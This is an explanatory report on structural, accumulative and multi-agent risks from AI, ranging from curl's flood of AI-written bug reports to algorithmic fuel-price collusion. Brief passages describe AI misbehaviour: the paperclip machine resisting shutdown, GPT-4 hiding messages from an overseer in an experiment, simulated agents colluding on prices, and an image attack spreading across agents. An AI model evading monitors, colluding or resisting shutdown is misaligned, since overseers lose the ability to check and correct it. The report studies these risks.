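# Structural and systemic harms from widespread AI agent deployment

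## Structural risk: harm that no single actor's choice explains

In AI research, structural risk is risk that arises from the incentives and environment in which people, firms and states make choices. AI can change that environment, which in turn shapes how people build and use AI. The idea comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an article in Lawfare.

A recent case concerns curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. During 2025 the project was flooded with chatbot-written security reports about flaws that did not exist, and on February 1, 2026 it stopped paying rewards for reports. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the reports then became both better and more numerous. By May, according to his *The pressure* (2026), more than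 one arrived each day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he said that assessing each report takes hours to days. The reports are mostly correct on the technical point but often wrong about whether the bug endangers anyone, so somebody has to read them carefully.

The people sending these reports have done nothing wrong. Accurate reports of flaws in such widely used software are helpful, and these bugs were there before anyone's AI found them. Together, though, the reports have overwhelmed a small team, and Stenberg lists more than two dozen other projects in the same position, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. Backlogs grow, and attackers can exploit known flaws that are waiting to be fixed. The software may well end up safer once the number of reports falls, but until then the maintainers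 have to handle the extra work.

Many of the tools behind such reports are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools, accounts or other software with limited supervision. These agents search code for weak points, build tests that reproduce a bug and sometimes write a patch, while people pick the targets. Agents of all kinds are becoming more common, though the best recent figure measures the capacity to run them rather than their use. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity overall had grown 2.6-fold.

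### The last link in the chain

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most discussions divided the dangers of AI into misuse risk and accident risk. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when a propagandist fakes a politician's voice. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. The curl case fits neither category well, because no one acts with malice and the tools do roughly what their users want.

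Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both accounts look only at the last link in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. The remedies then target only that link. Governments punish the culprit, companies write ethical guidelines for engineers, and regulators restrict the obviously dangerous product. This overlooks earlier links, where technology often contributes to harm by changing people's incentives.

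Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 as a historical example. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a series of defensive moves into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows what a structural cause would look like but doesn't prove that one operated.

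The objection rests on a distinction from social science between structure, the conditions under which people choose, and agency, the choosing itself. Structure includes incentives, rules and what people expect rivals to do. Accounts of misuse and accident are about agency, because each traces harm to one person, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, who could have made it much less likely by acting differently. The structural view starts from situations in which no single person could have done so. To identify them, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would stay about the same if one actor behaved differently. They don't name this question, so this report calls it the "one-actor test". They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which skier set it off. They conclude that if the structure is the problem,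 the remedy has to be collective.

The test gives a fairly clear result in the curl case, at least for the senders. Duplicate reports arrive because several people run the same tools on the same code, so if one of them stopped, another would often report the same bug. The project stopped paying bounties, but that did not stem the flow either, and by spring the reports were coming faster. This is weak evidence, since AI tools were improving over the same months and nobody knows how many reports would have come if the bounty had stayed.

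### Influence in both directions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe divide the structural view into two questions. One is how AI changes the situation in which people decide. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. AI might improve sensor data processing enough for a state to find and destroy its rival's submarines and mobile missiles. A government that feared this would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. Any war that followed need not involve AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the scenario illustrative and do not judge how plausible it is.

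Open-source software already provides a smaller example. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, points out that contributing to a project used to take real effort, which limited the number of contributions without anyone planning it. AI removed that effort, but reviewing contributions did not get easier at anything like the same rate. Stenberg quotes an estimate from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assuming half an hour per finding, the initial review came to $128,000 of engineers' time. Even at a tenth of that time per finding, the review would cost about forty times as much as the scan.

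Existing pressures also shape the AI that people build. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. Later investigations, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe report them, found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but lack of skill was not the main problem.

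States face similar pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. He knew that autonomous weapons could fail dangerously, but still expected the United States to build them if its adversaries gained a speed advantage by doing so.

Some of these examples do worse on the one-actor test than one would expect. The Uber crash, taken as a single event, fails it, because one engineer who left the car's emergency braking on would have saved a life. The structural reading works only for crashes across an industry in which every team fears looking slower than the next. The nuclear case is difficult for a different reason. It may involve only two states, and if the one with the better sensors held back, the other would have much less to fear. The structural view explains why neither is likely to hold back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write about the level of risk rather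 than single events, so the Uber example still fits their argument, but the wording of the test matters more than they acknowledge.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy and which Dafoe co-wrote, later turned the test into a definition. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems that no change to one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. Read literally, this definition excludes the best-known example from 2019, because an emergency brake is a safety control on one system.

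### A category or a way of looking

Several authors treat structural risk as a third category beside the other two. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) defines it as risk from how a system shapes its wider environment, which covers the nuclear example but not the Uber one. Shah and colleagues list it as a separate area alongside misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent) and mistakes, though they note that these areas overlap and do not cover every risk. They group risks by what might reduce them, and they set structural risks aside because these tend to need new norms or institutions, often with a different remedy for each risk.

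Clarke (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argues that structure is mainly a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes. Mass disinformation is misuse, but it also has structural causes if pressure to publish research put the models into the wrong hands. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Analysts can instead ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. Clarke still identifies two loose groups of risks that this perspective highlights. The first is AI risks with structural causes. The second is risks that hardly look like AI risks, such as nuclear war, to which AI contributes by changing incentives. Both groups overlap with misuse and accident.

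In a later comment under the post, Clarke went further, arguing that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture. Labelling each case by its main cause seemed needlessly confusing to Clarke, and it is unclear what it would mean for a case to be "mostly" due to one cause. This objection is hard to answer. Nobody has proposed a way to divide the Uber crash between a careless decision and the pressure behind it, and a fixed division would wrongly imply that the two causes simply add up, when the pressure contributed to the crash by influencing the decision.

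In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI safety researcher David Krueger (2023) objects mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as if they covered all existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. He argues that the large majority of this risk is structural in the way climate change is. He also objects to how the two words assign blame. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain. Krueger writes that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk of doing so for a large personal gain.

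Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, replied that the words suggest the opposite when a company puts a product on the market. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. "Structural," he argued, sounds as if no person or organization did anything wrong. Krueger conceded the point about rhetoric but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them toward less caution.

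Shah seems right about ordinary usage, and the exchange shows how the concept can be misused, since a firm under competitive pressure can blame structural pressures for its own choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument does not support that excuse. The fact that rivals would have cut the same corner explains a firm's decision but does not make it blameless. Steven Byrnes, another participant, defended a firm distinction between AI doing what its designers intended and AI doing what they never wanted. Yet he agreed that some harms are neither accidents nor misuse, and gave the example of a war in which AI systems on both sides follow their orders and humanity dies in the crossfire.

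### Two later classifications

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) use a decision tree to sort society-wide harms from AI by whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. Five of the six resulting types have identifiable creators, and include effects bigger or worse than the creators expected, willful indifference and weaponization. The remaining type, "diffusion of responsibility", for which they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe, covers harm from technology for which no single institution is primarily responsible. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off US share prices within minutes, a loss that people were able to reverse.

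Critch and Russell add a fictional example, the "production web". Companies adopt software that manages staff, then software that replaces managers. Firms that insist on keeping humans in charge fall behind and close. The automated firms trade mostly with one another because that is faster, until they form a loop that no longer needs human workers or customers and slowly uses up the resources humans need to live. No single company's refusal would change the outcome at any point, so the story passes the one-actor test almost by construction. The outcome depends on people failing to agree on when to stop, and Critch and Russell stipulate that failure.

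Critch and Russell acknowledge that their first type also serves as a hedge in case the other five leave something out. This makes the tree complete, but an investigator can learn from a remainder category only who was not in charge, and little about what produced the harm. Classifications based on a single responsible entity handle such cases even less well. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, sorts causes by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The trouble at curl is hard to classify by the first two criteria because it involves many humans and many AI tools, and everyone sent their reports intentionally without meaning to overwhelm the team.

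*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) proposes three categories of structural risk. The first two follow the two directions of influence between AI and its surroundings. "Antecedent structural causes" are pressures that shape AI, such as a race that pushes a company to release a model before testing it properly. "Antecedent AI system causes" are changes that AI makes to its surroundings, such as recommendation algorithms that shift what people read and believe. The paper adds a third category, "deleterious feedback loops". For example, companies race and cut corners, governments see a strategic contest and increase funding, the funding intensifies the race, and rival states respond in kind.

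The loops add something new, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe posed their two questions separately and said little about how the answers affect each other. The scheme works less well for classifying risks. Kilian calls the sorting something of a chicken-and-egg problem, because each loop contains both of the other categories, and concedes that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective. One of the paper's examples of a structural risk is somebody using AI to design a bioweapon, which would ordinarily be called misuse. It is hard to think of a risk that such a broad use of the term would exclude.

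### What is left if it is only a perspective

Clarke's reading undermines the concept's headline claims. If any risk can have structural causes, then Krueger's "large majority" has to mean that incentives contribute heavily to most of the paths to disaster he finds likely, rather than being a count of cases. People can dispute that claim one path at a time. Clarke's reading doesn't undermine the practice of looking beyond the immediate cause of a harm, or the two directions of influence.

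The one-actor test is also still useful if it measures how much of the risk would remain after the most helpful change that any one actor could make. The analyst then has to specify which actors to consider, and the answer can change a good deal depending on that choice. No single sender of bug reports can relieve the load on curl's maintainers, but a well-placed intermediary might. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the code-hosting platform GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. This is the companies' own account and covers only six projects, but it suggests that some of the load depends on who filters the findings.

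GitHub has also been overloaded. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that the company began a plan in October 2025 to expand capacity tenfold. By February 2026, as coding agents spread among developers, it had concluded that it needed to prepare for thirty times its current scale. Between early February and early March it had three major incidents, for which it took responsibility. No single developer's agent caused the strain, and no developer could have eased it alone by using agents less. GitHub could respond by rebuilding its systems and adding servers, but maintainers are harder to add, and Stenberg notes that their numbers are not rising as fast as the reports.

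## Accumulative existential risk: small harms that add up to collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), the philosopher Kasirzadeh argues that disinformation, surveillance, job losses and similar harms could together weaken society until it collapses permanently, even though none of them looks like an existential threat. She considers a world in which many strains occur at once in systems that depend on one another, and nobody recovers. The maintainers of curl, by contrast, may well catch up once the bug reports slow down.

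Researchers often treat those harms as separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, distinguished his fears about existential risk from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious."

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh uses the term decisive risk for the conventional picture, in which an AI that surpasses human intelligence could cause abrupt, large-scale events that kill everyone or permanently reduce humanity's potential. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad in total, and holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history."

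Her alternative is accumulative risk. Smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and recover, until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

Ord's passage conflicts with this less than it first appears to, because it concerns what counts as the catastrophe, and the accumulative path also ends in one event, the trigger. Kasirzadeh notes that Ord elsewhere describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices, and she adds that AI could do harm in the same way. The disagreement is about causes, particularly whether the final disaster requires one extremely powerful system.

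She compares the two paths on three points, starting with the source of the disruption. On the decisive path, the source is a single superintelligence with the wrong goal. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes resources and resists being switched off because both help it make paperclips. On the accumulative path, many different AI systems each cause limited trouble.

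The paths also differ in how trouble spreads. A superintelligence connected to the world's infrastructure can reach almost everything, so control of computers gives it control of markets, factories and power supplies. Ordinary AI systems affect particular parts of society, and disruption passes from one part to another only where the two are linked.

The last difference is how the catastrophe develops. Each resource the paperclip machine gains makes the next easier to get and human intervention harder, so the situation worsens quickly and without recoveries. On the accumulative path, disruptions interact over a long period, and society partially recovers at times but gradually loses its ability to correct them.

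A catastrophe can unfold slowly without being accumulative in this sense. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) includes scenarios in which a misaligned AI takes over and extinction follows only later, which is a delayed catastrophe with a single main cause. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a case that is harder to classify, in which AIs slowly gather power and then destroy humanity all at once. They count this as accumulative, but it fits only half of the definition. The build-up is slow, but the AIs strike deliberately, and society need not have become fragile beforehand.

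### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER." MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants and internet-connected devices are everywhere by 2040. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can no longer rely on messages that seem to come from someone they trust. Criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked machines attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as authoritarian states, and citizens censor themselves because someone might be watching.

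Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes have prevented an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centered bloc with rival digital currencies.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while minor faults in AI systems grow into failures of healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together, and regional conflicts escalate into larger wars. She writes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

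### Five premises

Kasirzadeh does not number her premises, but the argument needs these five:

1. Many AI systems cause local disruptions.
2. Links between parts of society, such as the economy, politics and the military, spread the disruptions and compound them.
3. Resilience falls faster than people repair it.
4. Below some threshold, a modest shock brings collapse.
5. The collapse is unrecoverable.

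The local disruptions are the least controversial part of the argument. The overload at curl and GitHub is a mild example. The argument requires only that such harms keep occurring, not that they reach the extreme figures imagined for 2040.

She explains how they spread using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. When one power station fails, the failure can cascade through the grid. Similarly, one AI system's error can become another's input, or a disturbance can circulate among trading programs and grow each time round. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, also identified several ways AI could cause cascading failures in essential systems. But connections can also make a system more robust. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) points out that before the financial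 crisis, banks short of cash could borrow from other banks, which kept the system robust until reserves had fallen too far.

One objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to use, because nobody can track how countless small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage. The paperclip story is simple because it leaves out how AI interacts with society, while her model gives researchers reason to look for compounding effects and early signs of instability, and to test the idea in simulations. This is a good reason to do the research, but it only partly answers the objection, because a realistic model can still be useless for prediction. She acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how the feedback loops interact or which signals would warn of an approaching threshold.

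#### Damage and repair

The argument depends heavily on its premise about repair. Suppose, using invented numbers, that society's resilience starts at 100, that society collapses when resilience falls to 40, and that AI does 8 points of damage every year. If people repair 5 points a year, resilience falls by 3 points a year and society collapses after 20 years. If they repair 8, it never collapses. The exact threshold matters less, because lowering it from 40 to 20 delays the collapse by just under seven years, while repairing three more points a year prevents it.

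So a list of AI harms cannot establish the conclusion without some estimate of how well people repair the damage. Kasirzadeh says little about repair. Her diagram of the accumulative path has a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries, but she assumes the downward trend. She does suggest that accumulated damage reduces society's capacity to correct itself. If yearly repair in the illustration is 5% of remaining resilience, rather than a fixed 5 points, society crosses the threshold much sooner, in the fifteenth year.

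Repair could also increase as resilience falls. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains feedback that reinforces the risks but none that restrains them. In the scenario, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as if people would not reflect on what was happening to them, organize and fight over it. Jedlička's examples of such opposition are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812; the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s; and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on the use of AI in their 2023 strike. Such reactions could change the outcome. Suppose that yearly repair starts at 5 points and rises by one point for every ten points of resilience lost. Resilience then levels off at 70 instead of collapsing.

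The criticism is a little too sweeping. Kasirzadeh mentions feedback that limits a disturbance, and the citizens she describes do resist surveillance, though this only provokes more of it. Still, her scenario covers more than a decade of mounting crisis without one successful strike, election or law. Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and conflict over AI could turn violent and add to the disruption. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias, since societies' past success at correcting themselves does not guarantee success with AI. Politics therefore makes the rate of repair much harder to predict but does not clearly raise it.

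Evidence from outside AI is also mixed. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) report that frequent disturbances made past human populations more resilient. If this applies to modern societies, a series of small shocks might strengthen them. But a food and water specialist quoted in *Expert Assessment* warns that farmers lose resilience when they depend too heavily on any one technology, because resilience comes from having a variety of crops, techniques and tools. Both could be true, since people can learn from one shock and still lose the alternatives they would need in the next.

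#### The missing threshold

Kasirzadeh does not say where the threshold lies. She leaves that question outside the paper's scope but lists what might help answer it, including historical precedents, expert consensus and continuous monitoring. Unless the threshold is known, the premise is very hard to test, because a society that has not collapsed may not have reached the threshold yet.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) shows how a theory could derive a tipping point from its equations instead of assuming one. In its mathematical model, AI assistance can replace the exploration a system needs to maintain its capacity to adapt. As long as AI use stays below a critical level, a sufficiently capable system can remain in a stable state of high capacity. But if its capacity drops below a certain minimum, that capacity declines toward zero, even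 though the high state is still possible in principle. The model also implies that current performance is a poor guide to resilience, because a system can do well today while losing the ability to cope with change. However, the model concerns adaptive capacity in general and can't be used to determine a threshold for civilization.

The 2040 scenario doesn't support this premise. Kasirzadeh writes in her introduction that a modest perturbation could cause a fragile world to collapse, but the trigger in her scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. That would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is impossible to tell how much of the collapse results from the years of erosion before it.

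#### Would it be permanent?

One objection is that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilization, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic disrupted economies and supply chains around the world without destroying them.

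*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines irreversible civilizational collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future for civilization, even if people survive. Permanence is hard to establish, and the paper notes that severe disruption is a weaker claim. A global collapse could be permanent if it left no intact region to help the others rebuild. But all regions are less likely to fail together if, as Jedlička expects, the United States, Europe and China adopt AI at different speeds and under different institutions. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker reading, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential. Her argument supports this reading much better, because the harm would not have to be permanent.

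### How much of the scenario is misuse?

Kasirzadeh describes the attack on three continents' power grids as orchestrated, so someone is responsible for it, though she does not say who. Much of what comes before the attack is also misuse in the ordinary sense, including the identity theft, the engineered pathogens and the targeted propaganda. Governments could do a great deal to prevent this particular future by catching criminals and securing power grids.

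Other parts of the scenario fit the structural account better. No single employer causes mass unemployment, and no single trading firm makes the markets unstable. The scenario is therefore a mixed case under the one-actor test. Without the attackers, the blackouts would not have happened that day, but the world would still have been fragile when the next shock came. A cleaner case would begin with something ordinary, such as a storm or a faulty software update, that a healthier society would have absorbed. Her definition allows for this, since it requires a triggering event but not malice.

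### Losing influence without collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Kasirzadeh's paper as related work but describes a different danger. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. Labor has received around 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and much of their bargaining power. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states.

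All of this can happen without a breakdown. In the milder version, the economy grows quickly, crime falls and public services improve, while people gradually lose any say in what these gains are for. In the more severe version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many cannot meet their basic needs, even though the economy as a whole looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even terrible past regimes relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. AI could remove that limit. The danger they describe is that society keeps working without people, so a measure of its resilience might stay at 100 throughout.

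Other papers blur this distinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines accumulative risk almost exactly as Kasirzadeh does, then models it as people losing their jobs to AI until they can no longer afford to survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "accumulative" for gradual disempowerment. It uses "decisive" for sudden collapse after a hidden build-up of vulnerability, which is close to what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative.

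### Repeated everyday use

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term for a more modest kind of risk, one that develops through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. In their main example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and acceptable on its own, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming one interpretation until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

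Li and colleagues' central claim, which they call the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, is that safety work focused on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents risks underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. Such harms could contribute to the disruptions in Kasirzadeh's first premise, but they could also affect only the user. Li and colleagues do not claim that these harms are as severe as existential threats.

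The evidence so far is limited. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. In a four-week chatbot trial, the type of conversation researchers assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the trial cannot show whether heavier use was the cause.

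## Harms that arise when many AI agents interact

Some harms arise only when AI agents interact, unlike the harm that repeated conversations with a single flattering assistant can do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-agent risks, meaning risks that appear, or become much harder to manage, when several agents interact. Its examples are smaller in scale than the 2040 scenario by Kasirzadeh, one of its co-authors, and most come from experiments or real events.

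### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail, depending on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, under which drivers pull over to the right. They trained another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, while copies without this training failed in 2.

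Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for anyone else. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing fit this definition. Piatti and colleagues (2024) had 15 language models share simulated fishing grounds, pastures and a polluted environment. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

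Agents collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete or to check one another. The usual example is sellers who agree to keep prices high, but collusion can also undermine safety measures that use one AI system to watch another. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 passed hidden messages to a second model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing.

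AI agents can cause conflict even when each one is faithful to its own user. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. If everyone's assistant does this, the restaurants look full, and someone who wants to book just one table may get none. Because the conflict is between the users, making the assistants more obedient does not resolve it, and making them faster makes it worse.

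Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating, but warn that more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse. They also say that capable agents could find compromises that people overlook, or act as mediators. That would help only if users were willing to let their agents make concessions.

### What makes these failures more likely

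The classification also includes seven risk factors. Some agents may know things that others do not (information asymmetries), or be unable to make promises that others believe (commitment and trust). A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has (emergent agency), and attackers gain new openings when agents take instructions from one another (multi-agent security). The other three factors, network effects, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics, explain particularly well why testing one agent at a time can miss a danger.

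How errors and attacks spread among agents depends on how the agents are connected. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions about the originals. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, although no single rewrite did much damage. Attacks can spread the same way. Gu and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents and found that one manipulated image could compromise all of them, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the population. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, twenty steps would be enough to reach a million.

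Developers and customers keep the models that perform well and drop the others. This selection can spread traits that win in competition, even if nobody wants them. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a cooperation game over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Google's Gemini agents often fell below 60%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking matters less than the finding that models with similar abilities produced very different societies.

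Agents can destabilise a system when they keep adjusting to one another. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. If one seller always charges 1% less than its rival and the rival always charges 25% more, each round raises the price by nearly 24%, and a $50 book passes $24 million after about sixty rounds. Each rule is sensible if the other seller's price stays fixed. That episode was harmless, but the flash crash of 2010 was far more serious. Hammond and colleagues note that later research found high-frequency trading programs had contributed to the crash without causing it.

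### Prices set by algorithms

The best field evidence of harm from interacting algorithms comes from German petrol stations, and it predates agents built on language models. Pricing software that learns from past sales and competitors' prices became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised profit margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

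Stations do not announce which software they use, so the researchers inferred it from prices. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, the team looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behavior, including how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, which happened at about 20% of stations. Adopters might have differed from other stations anyway, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to isolate the effect of the software.

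Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose by roughly 15% on average. In small markets where every station adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than in those where none did. Hammond and colleagues give lower figures, 9% and 28%, from an earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors.

The comparison with monopolies is the strongest reason to suspect weaker competition. If the gains had come only from better predictions of demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. After adoption, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until the others respond, so if they respond at once, it has little reason to cut.

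Drivers paid for these margins, so the harm is realised, although the researchers inferred both who used the software and how it raised margins. Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies. They also could not tell whether neighboring stations had bought the same product. If they had, its supplier might have been coordinating the stations.

In a town with two stations, the harm seems to fail the one-actor test. Margins rose only where both stations adopted the software, so either owner could apparently have kept prices down by refusing it, though that would have meant giving up the extra profit.

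For agents built on language models, the evidence of collusion so far comes from simulations. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation in which companies run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in simulated markets, and at least one kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three sellers. Real companies' agents will differ from one another more than simulated ones, which may make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models agents that differ in how much they care about future profits. In its model, less patient agents have more to gain from undercutting competitors now, which makes high prices harder to sustain. The paper also notes that Delta Air Lines has announced it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, which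 is evidence of adoption but not of collusion.

### Why a thousand agents can behave like ten

Agents can also cause harm collectively without responding to one another. In a correlated failure, many systems fail at the same time in the same way because they share a model, data or a supplier.

Suppose that each of *n* agents sells its shares on a given day with probability *p*, and that the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ. On average *np* agents sell, whatever the correlation. The variance of the number selling is

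*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The part outside the square brackets comes from each agent's own variance, *p*(1 − *p*), and the part inside comes from its correlation with the *n* − 1 other agents. With 1,000 agents and a 1% chance of selling, an average of 10 agents sell each day. If the agents decide independently, the standard deviation is about 3, so a day with 30 sellers would be extremely unlikely. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32.

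That correlation can arise if all the agents follow a shared decision on a random 10% of days and decide separately on the rest. If the shared decision is to sell on 1% of those days, all 1,000 agents sell at once on about one day in a thousand. An inspector who watched any one agent would still see it sell on 1% of days.

Adding more agents does not help when they are correlated. With a million agents and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of sellers is still more than three times the average, compared with about 1% of the average if the agents are independent. At that correlation, the effective number of independent agents, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], is about 10 for the thousand agents here and never exceeds 10 however many join them.

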